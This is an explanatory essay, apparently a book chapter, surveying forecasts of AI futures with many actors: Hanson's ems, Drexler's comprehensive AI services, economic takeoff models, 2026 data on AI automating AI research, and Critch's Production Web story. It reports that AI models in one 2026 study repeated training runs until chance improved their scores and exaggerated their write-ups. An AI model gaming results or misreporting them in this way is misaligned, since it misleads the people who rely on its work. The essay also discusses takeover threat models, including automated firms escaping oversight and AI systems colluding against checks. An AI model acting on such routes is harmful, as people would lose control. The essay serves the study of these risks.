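Caplan accepted the premise that ems are possible but disputed the reasoning that follows from it, mainly about growth. In an exchange with Hanson (Econlib, 2016), he put the chance that ems would make the world economy start doubling every month at one in a million, and called that generous. He expected zoning, regulation, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent it. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry, and that a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming obstacles at an ever faster pace.

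In another Econlib post, Caplan wrote that the world economy would never double even in a year. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure no technology could double in that time, a fair question about such a strong claim. A one-in-a-million chance also seems far too low, given that growth has sped up enormously before. But Caplan's criticism weakens Hanson's specific estimate. The time a 3D printer takes to print its parts doesn't include the time a whole economy needs to build mines and power stations and get building permits. If those steps take years, ems could still transform the economy, but much more slowly than the book suggests.

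A second objection concerns who holds power. Caplan thought employers would choose to copy humble, obedient workaholics, which would make much of what Hanson says about em society irrelevant. He expected humans to own most of the wealth and remain in charge, as shareholders control a car company without building the cars. Hanson replied in the comments that control is not so easy, citing how little control shareholders have over public firms today. If Caplan is right, the number of powers in an em world depends much more on how many humans own ems than on how many clans there are.

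Caplan also argued that if ems are as human as Hanson says, they are dangerous. He supposed that each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. Because many em generations pass in one human year, he calculated a risk of about 40% per year, which requires roughly 100 generations. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a human year contains about 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk is about 18%. This is still alarming, although the calculation assumes that each generation's decision is independent of the last. Hanson said he had offered only a reasonable hope that ems would treat humans as we treat retirees, whom we rarely rob because doing so would threaten laws that everyone relies on.

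### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made real progress on all three technologies but are far from a human em. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

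Scanning has advanced furthest. Scientists have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Mammal brains are much harder to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the results. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost more than $8 trillion even at $100 per neuron.

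Models of how the cells behave are further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that a wiring map alone does not show how the neurons behave. Computers are less of an obstacle. Researchers have run greatly simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, and the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

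In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for how connections change with experience. This is a serious gap for Hanson's economics, because an emulation that cannot learn cannot train for a job. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford project that would train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, but there are doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

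The Allen Institute, which took part in the 2025 report, expects human emulation to take a few more decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064. Other kinds of AI already write much of the code at leading laboratories, so they will very probably reach human level before emulations do, which is the reverse of the order that Hanson's book assumes.

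### If other AI comes first

In a 2012 talk, Hanson separated the predictions that apply to any robots able to replace human workers from those that apply only to ems. Cheap copying, falling wages, rapid growth and the growing importance of owning property belong to the first group, so they do not depend on ems. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he attributes the next great acceleration in growth to AI, perhaps in the form of brain emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms."

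The book's clans apply less easily to ordinary AI systems. Most of the book's independent actors exist because ems come from many different people, each with their own talents, loyalties and claims to property. Ordinary AI systems come from developers, so if five companies have competitive models, there may be only five "clans," and each begins as the property of its maker. Competition among five sellers could still push prices down toward the cost of hardware, but it would be much easier for five sellers to collude than for a thousand, and much easier for one government to control them all.

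Shulman's argument carries over better to AI. He applied it to intelligent software in general when he presented *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* at Oxford in January 2010. An AI system need not fear death as humans do, so its developer might not have to search for a rare personality that accepts deletion. Hanson's objection that specialized copies drift apart would still apply if the copies kept learning on the job. It would be weaker if the developer could collect what the copies had learned and train it into the next model, which Hanson assumed nobody could do with ems.

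## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The ems in Hanson's book are whole minds that own property and look for work. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI need not resemble a person. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out his model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which services perform tasks that include building new services.

Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and much of it responds to Bostrom's arguments. He grants that people could build the self-improving agent of the foom scenario, a system that pursues its own goals, and thinks they probably will unless someone prevents it. But he sees such an agent as a possible product of advanced AI research, and he thinks the research can go just as fast without it.

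### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler's main argument starts from the assumption that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks, so he concludes that these advances will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

If AI will eventually do everything people can do, it will also do AI research. Drexler adds that no system has to modify itself for this to happen. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, comparing network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the search would cover. One team's improved tool helps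 other teams build theirs, so progress can accelerate across the whole field without depending on any single system.

Hanson quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who noticed that Drexler had made a similar move in nanotechnology, replacing the idea of tiny self-copying robots with that of very small-scale factories that do not copy themselves.

Progress of this kind could still be extremely fast. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. If AI takes over 90 of those hours, the same people can complete ten projects in the time they used to spend on one, and if it takes over 99, they can complete a hundred. These figures ignore the time computers need to run experiments, but they show why automating the last few tasks matters so much. Drexler sees no obvious limit to progress per hour of human effort. He worries that people waiting for a self-modifying agent will be complacent about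 an acceleration that has already begun. He disagrees with the foom scenario about where improvement takes place, but he does not predict that it will be slow.

### What counts as a service

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a LessWrong summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service more precisely as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time."

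Drexler's main example is language translation. A translation system receives a text, produces a version in another language and stops. It might need deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering to translate very well, but it would use that knowledge only to choose the right words. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalizes any computation it spends on other projects. Gathering power or resisting shutdown would not improve its translations. Drexler concludes that high intelligence does not by itself produce the drive for resources and self-preservation that Bostrom expected of agents with open-ended goals.

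Drexler also separates ability from learning. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert, and developers can release a fixed version of an AI system. The collection of services as a whole keeps learning because some services build others. When a client has a task that no existing system can do, a development service trains a new system or combines several existing ones. The collection can come to cover every task this way, and he says "comprehensive" in his term means essentially what "general" means in AGI.

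A deadline alone would not make a service safe, because a system with an hour to design a drug might do better if it could seize a thousand extra computers in that time. Drexler expects developers to impose limits from outside by restricting what a system can read, how large it is, what it remembers between tasks and how much computing power it gets. Shah was more worried about systems that learn or plan while in use, which can happen even after training has ended if a system can use an external memory.

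### Why Drexler expects many systems

Developing an AI system takes different tools and resources from using it. A translation program doesn't need to include the tools for designing translation programs, and developers can spend far more computing power on training than any single use would justify. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars that pool their experience. A thousand cars gather driving experience a thousand times as fast as one, a central team trains an improved version on all of it, and every car downloads the result.

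This is a good reason to expect many systems but a poor one to expect many owners. A company with a million cars collects as much driving data in one day as a company with 10,000 cars collects in 100 days, so central learning favors the company with the largest fleet.

Drexler also argues from the division of labor. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other, so different people learn them in parallel, and a firm would gain little by merging the two jobs. He expects the same of AI, and cites a 2017 translation system in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks' specialties emerged during training, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. But all the networks were parts of a single model, so specialization can occur without increasing the number of systems or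 owners.

Drexler's remaining argument is that a very capable AI system will exist alongside others of similar ability, whereas older discussions often imagined a superintelligence in a box with only humans outside. An AI design is software, which developers can train and run as often as they like, so anyone who can make one such system can make others with different training and different jobs. He also argues that the world's AI research as a whole will be more capable than any one system it produces. Developers can therefore ask several systems for competing proposals and have others look for faults in them. They can make it hard for the systems to collude by varying their training and keeping critics from remembering earlier rounds.

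Drexler's point about peers is strongest within a single organization. A laboratory that has just trained a new model can run thousands of copies of it the same afternoon, with different instructions, while its rivals still have to build their own. Each copy then has many comparable systems as peers, but all of them may belong to one laboratory.

### How one owner could hold all the services

Drexler discusses ownership in a short section near the end of the report. Many independent groups were doing AI research in 2019, and he thought this could continue. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate budgets. If private tools drive steeply accelerating progress, wide gaps could open between competitors, and one leader could end up with the strongest capabilities. AI research would involve much the same tasks whether it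 stayed spread across many groups or became concentrated in one.

A company could meet every part of Drexler's definition and still dominate the world if no rival had anything comparable. Its directors could direct 10,000 services toward one aim, with some writing software and others designing weapons or planning campaigns, even though each service has a bounded task and none has ambitions. Drexler suggests in his preface that problems with AI's own choices are relatively tractable, and that the harder questions concern how people might choose to use it.

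Drexler also distinguishes a "supercapability" from a "superpower," two ideas that Bostrom's readers tend to merge. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower, in Bostrom's sense, must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of everyone else, so only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. If five projects can all design weapons far beyond today's, each has a supercapability but none has a superpower. Superintelligence therefore does not automatically bring dominance. But Drexler adds that a project that applies AI to AI research might gain a large lead over the runner-up, and that this lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

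Hanson, who reviewed the report in 2019, saw it as similar to his own argument that innovation is not very lumpy. He took Drexler to be arguing the same about tasks, so that many narrow services, often from separate firms, could replace one broad system. Hanson argued that separate firms make economic sense because companies tend to do work themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise do better to buy it. If AI services have clear interfaces, as Drexler expects, buying should be easy. Hanson added that anyone afraid of giant AI firms should start with the policies that already favor large technology firms, such as patent pools and regulations with fixed compliance costs. His argument about buying gives the model a mechanism for keeping many separate owners, which Drexler's own text lacks, but it assumes that the best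 services are for sale.

### Security in a world of services

Drexler expects superintelligent services to be available before superintelligent agents with goals of their own, and his hope for a stable world depends on this order because it would give people time to prepare. AI systems would invent attacks and test defenses against them in simulations that favor the attacker. People would then install the defenses with resources to spare, along with surveillance good enough to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do. A hostile superintelligence that appeared later would face equally intelligent and far better equipped defenders. Drexler prefers this plan to building an agent that takes control of the world on humanity's behalf. He thinks people would never agree on such an agent's values, and that powerful states would act to stop it before it succeeded.

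In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked where the time to prepare would come from. He argued that as soon as services are good enough, someone could assemble them into an agent or use them to design one, and would have a strong motive to do so if they could take over the world before the defenses are ready. Shah guessed that Drexler would say the agent would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that police and armed forces using the same services could then handle it, so Drexler would not need a special plan. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services do not, which Drexler does list as a difference between the two.

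The plan's security system, which would watch everyone and be able to stop any attack, comes close to a singleton of Bostrom's peacekeeping kind. If one government or company ran it, the world would be unipolar even if thousands of firms supplied the AI. Several powers might instead run it jointly, which would resemble Shulman's treaty between rival superorganisms. Drexler wants the system to be impartial and mentions that different legal orders could coexist, but he doesn't say who would control it.

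### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract picture of AI development still fit well, although the technology was quite unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology could translate, summarize, write code, search the internet and answer medical questions.

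In 2019 Drexler had argued that anyone building a general agent would have to pack the abilities of a collection of services into one system, which would be harder than building the services and would bring no clear benefit. Language models then showed that a single system can acquire very broad abilities in training. Drexler conceded that this undercut his argument from complexity significantly, though not decisively. He also wrote that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought and that people seemed likely to build them, though he still saw little need for them. If he is right about that, the period of preparation in his security plan may be short or nonexistent, as Dai had feared.

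Other parts of Drexler's account held up better. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, so general ability makes specialization easier. They also use models to write training data and to judge the answers of models in training, which is the kind of distributed improvement Drexler described. His distinction between learning and acting also fits, since a language model learns a great deal from text before it performs tasks for users.

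However, the translator, the programmer and the medical adviser may now all be versions of one model from one company. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a longtime admirer, says Drexler has little to say about the trend toward very large models that only a few organizations can afford. Drexler's 2023 review of his report skips a dozen sections, including the one on centralization. This omission is serious for anyone who cites his services model as a reason to expect many owners, because the move to general AI models weakened the link between a variety of services and a variety of suppliers.

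### Intelligence as a resource

In 2026, Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 articles from the previous two years. Its central claim is that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether "the AI" will cooperate or rebel, because people are building a growing capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems. Animals evolved a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, but developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks.

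Drexler proposes that people organize AI the way they already organize large projects. Competing systems draw up plans and criticize one another's, and people choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialized systems carry out the parts within fixed budgets, while monitors report problems. No component has to be fully trustworthy, because others check its work. Drexler accepts that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but argues that developers can get superintelligent results without building one.

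The 2026 framework also includes a reason for rival powers to share the gains from AI, which the 2019 report barely touched on. Suppose AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger. A state could accept half of the total, or gamble on a race in which the winner gets 90% and the loser is left with what it has today, half of the present total. If the state wants as much as possible, it should gamble when its chance of winning is above about 56%. But Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same as the one before (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, the state needs at least a 92% chance of winning, and more if losing would leave it worse off than today. He doubts that anyone could be so confident of winning an AI race.

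If Drexler is right, some attempts at dominance might never start. The weak point of his argument is that a state may still race out of fear that its rival will use any advantage against it, however much wealth there is to share. Drexler acknowledges this, and says that abundance would have to come with effective defenses and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. He declines to assign probabilities to any of this.

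### Whether buyers want agents

Some critics doubt that a collection of services could keep up with a unified system. Shah thought services would come first, but that a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks, because in computer vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from parts. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose comment appears in *open thread 208* of the blog Astral Codex Ten, also expects unified systems without separate modules. Hanson quotes a critic who argues that very powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Language models are evidence for these critics' view of how to build a capable system, but they have not settled whether people will give such a system open-ended goals.

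The most serious objection is that many buyers will want to let AI systems act on their own. A company that finds that its AI adviser is better than its managers may tell it to maximize profits and leave it running. Drexler mentions such money-maximizing agents in his report and admits that they raise particularly difficult problems. His general answer is that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a car or intercepting a missile, but that quality matters more in strategy, so senior people will have time to weigh the options and will want to keep their authority.

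That answer gets weaker as AI gets faster. If a job takes a month and human approval takes a day, the approval adds about 3% to the total. If AI cuts the job to an hour, the same approval makes the process take 25 times as long. McCluskey worried that people checking each step of a search for a cancer cure could delay it by hours or perhaps months. A manager who always accepts the AI's advice also adds little except delay. Drexler could reply that AI systems can help people check faster, and that the harm from a bad strategic decision may justify a long wait. But a firm that waits might fall behind competitors that don't.

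Buyers want systems that work on their own for long periods. According to *AI #151*, by January 2026 a large share of AI news had for weeks been about Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic products in which a model does long programming and office jobs with little supervision. Developers also run teams of agents, in which one agent divides up a job and others do the parts. These teams look rather like the organizations Drexler describes, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts current "agentic" products as task-focused work rather than the independent pursuit of goals.

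Under Drexler's definition, an agent that spends three days converting a program to another language and then stops is providing a service, but an agent told to manage a fund and keep increasing its value is not. Much of the programming work is of the first kind, which supports Drexler. But the same model can do both jobs, and the main difference may be a sentence in its instructions. In 2019 he could argue that an open-ended agent would be a separate, harder project with little benefit, but in 2026 a customer who wants one may only have to leave out the stopping point. A team of copies of one model also provides weaker checks than Drexler had in mind, since the copy that reviews a plan is likely to share the blind spots of the copy that wrote it.

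## Economic takeoff spread across many firms and countries

Hanson and Drexler expect many AI systems largely because of how people build AI. Other forecasters start from how people will use it. They think AI will change the world mainly by automating ordinary work, which takes chips, electricity, factories, data and paying customers. No single project has more than a small share of these, and much of the supply is in other countries. To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would have to keep doing business with it.

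### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes the best-known argument for gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. Christiano thinks this earlier system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with AGI itself. The owner of the strongest system would therefore face rivals and armies that already use AI nearly as good.

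People call this a slow takeoff, but Christiano expects AI to change the world sooner than supporters of a fast takeoff do. They think life may stay fairly normal until one system pulls far ahead, while he expects the economy to be growing at a startling rate by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. At the time of that debate, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He now gives about the same chance to superintelligence within a year, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling first unless the economy took years to respond.

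The argument assumes that an unfinished version is useful, as a translation program is when it gets nine-tenths of its sentences right. This has mostly been true of AI so far, since companies sell each generation of models despite its mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees, the unfinished version seems to be of little use, like a bridge that covers nine-tenths of a river. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI companies try to make every version useful.

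He is less persuasive about who will own the systems. Continuous progress means that the strongest system will follow slightly weaker ones, but those may all be the same company's earlier models. If the company keeps its best models for its own use, outsiders may see a sudden jump where its staff saw steady progress.

### Broad automation or research

Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic case in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think several heads of AI companies overrate research and development (R&D) when they expect AI to do the most good there, for example by curing diseases. Output per hour of work in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only about a fifth of that to public and private R&D. About half came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest from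 better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

Americans spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so a company whose AI could do any job would have far more work to sell outside research than in it. Most of the value of the company's discoveries would also go to other people.

Their second argument is that research requires much more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or running long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They expect the takeoff to be "diffuse and salient," with waves of automation that displace many workers before AI transforms science.

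AI research might be an exception, because better AI can help build still better AI. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, more of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, and labor and computing counted equally, the standard formula would be:

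Y = (½L^(−3/7) + ½E^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labor and E is computing power for experiments, all set to 1 at the start. If E stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Y approaches 2^(7/3), or about 5, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up research only about fivefold without more chips.

Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. The limit makes an endless explosion unlikely, but one laboratory could still gain a large lead. If it alone had a fivefold speedup, it would do five years of work in one.

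Broad use doesn't guarantee many suppliers either. Nearly every business in a city uses electricity, but they may all buy it from the same company. Erdil and Barnett give good reasons to expect AI companies to need millions of customers, which supports Hanson's point about the drawbacks of secrecy. Their argument is less useful for predicting how many such companies there will be.

### AI as normal technology

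In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to take much longer. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can have very large effects. They distinguish inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan gave an example from software, in which language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters.

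A company can release a new model overnight, but a hospital has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think diffusion in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also consider benchmarks poor predictors of economic effects, because benchmarks measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of products.

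A test from October 2026 partly supports these forecasts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that their colleagues do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task one of their researchers gave it, so the models have improved quickly. Hong and colleagues still find that AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

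Slow diffusion does not necessarily favor a multipolar outcome. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new model, but the laboratory that built it can start using it the same day. If the laboratory adopts new models faster than outside institutions do, the gap between them widens. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring only if, to become powerful, the laboratory needs those institutions as customers, suppliers or regulators.

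### Can one project outgrow the world?

A single project that starts with 2% of world output would have to double about 5.6 more times than the rest of the world to match its output, because the rest starts out 49 times as large. If the project doubles every year and the rest doubles every four years, the project gains three-quarters of a doubling each year and catches up after about seven and a half years. In general, a project with starting share s catches up after log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/P − 1/R) years, where P and R are the doubling times, in years, of the project and the rest of the world.

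These assumptions are generous to the project. Two percent of world output is more than $2 trillion a year, which exceeds the sales of any existing company. A project that started with 0.1% would need about 13 years. It would also have to keep doubling every year without affecting anyone else's growth, which is unrealistic for a project that trades.

| Situation | Project doubles every | Rest doubles every | Time to equal the rest |
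|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on outsiders | 1 year | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| Licenses help outsiders grow | 1 year | 2 years | 11 years |
| Suppliers limit the project | 2 years | 4 years | 22.5 years |
| Both | 2 years | 2 years | Never |
| Project grows much faster | 3 months | 4 years | 1.5 years |

Licensing has a large effect because it raises the rest of the world's growth rate. Selling finished services has a smaller effect unless customers gain a great deal from them. The project catches up with the rest of the world after nearly nine years if each extra dollar of its output also makes outsiders 50 cents richer, but never catches up if it makes them a full dollar richer.

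Buying also means that the project's output can grow only as fast as its suppliers can deliver chips, power stations and buildings, unless it outbids other buyers. A project that already used a tenth of the world's AI chips could grow tenfold by buying all of them, but this would give it only about three of the seven or so doublings it needs. After that it would have to wait for new factories or use its AI to help its suppliers expand, which would also benefit their other customers.

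But output is an imperfect measure of power. A state with much less than half of world output might take control if it had far better weapons, while a company with half of world output might still have to obey its government. The calculation also assumes that a project has to buy more to become more capable, when better software could improve it without more spending.

### Acceleration inside the data center

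In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies have detailed data on how they do it. Any company that automates it also gains a major advantage over competitors. Improved models can be used for further research immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

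Whether that workforce would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software expands the AI workforce enough to more than offset the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

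A project in this position would not need more chips or customers for a while, so the limits in the growth calculation would not yet apply to it. But training each new model takes months, which could slow it down. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

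*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these forces in one condition. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery directly, by making the next idea easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI more capable of helping with research. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly and by 0.3% through better AI. The total, 0.7%, is less than the original 1%, so growth slows unless people add chips or researchers. If better AI contributed 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.1% and growth would accelerate by itself.

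They calibrate the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that each one-point rise in the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. The gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, although it seems to be rising. They also think AI could get much better at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work. A laboratory could then get far ahead on research benchmarks without gaining much economic or military power.

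### AI research by AI in 2026

By November 2026, the leading laboratories were handing over much of their research work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

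The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Different analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

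Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of capabilities progress would imply. Capabilities depend on computing power and algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labor and experiments. If these matter equally, its pace rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it with labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The staff's own informal estimate is about 12 times. If experiments are as hard to replace as Erdil and Barnett suspect, the required speedup would be even larger.

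Anthropic keeps adding computing power, so a doubled pace is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. But Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation, in which each speedup causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Results on tests of research judgment are more mixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to design experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), matching their results with less than half the computing time. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick,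 easily checked results, which favors AI.

AI did much worse when it had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to devise a new training method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated the results. A laboratory that relied on such results would need people to check every one.

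Models are also weak at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what research communities later published, and found that models were better at identifying promising directions than at turning them into concrete approaches.

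Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it took over research. That order now looks doubtful inside the leading laboratories, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, unlike the medical research in their example. Their point about computing power has held up better. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and according to Udinmwen the heaviest users reached $23,000. Automated research also uses chips that customers want to rent, so a laboratory gives up some sales to run it.

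## Failure stories with many AI systems and what they assume

If AI spreads across many firms and countries, and no project gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest, people could still lose control of their economies and governments, or even die out. Several writers have described how this might happen without any single system taking over. Their stories share a handful of assumptions about companies, owners and governments, and critics have disputed all of these assumptions.

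### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that begins with a new algorithm combining language skills with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, working methods and internal messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that leave more decisions to people start to fall behind, so they automate too.

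The most automated firms negotiate faster than the others and soon trade heavily among themselves. Firms in construction, real estate, materials and utilities do business with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without input from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

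Oversight fails gradually. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Antitrust law is designed to prevent harm to consumers, but consumers are receiving many cheap goods. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep expanding and use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

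### Robust agent-agnostic processes

In one of Critch's several versions of the story, coding assistants come first, and engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs. This version is closer to what has happened since, as AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic while people still run the company.

In another version, some banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms spend their money. But some countries attract the firms with looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Citizens ask their governments to shut the firms down, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

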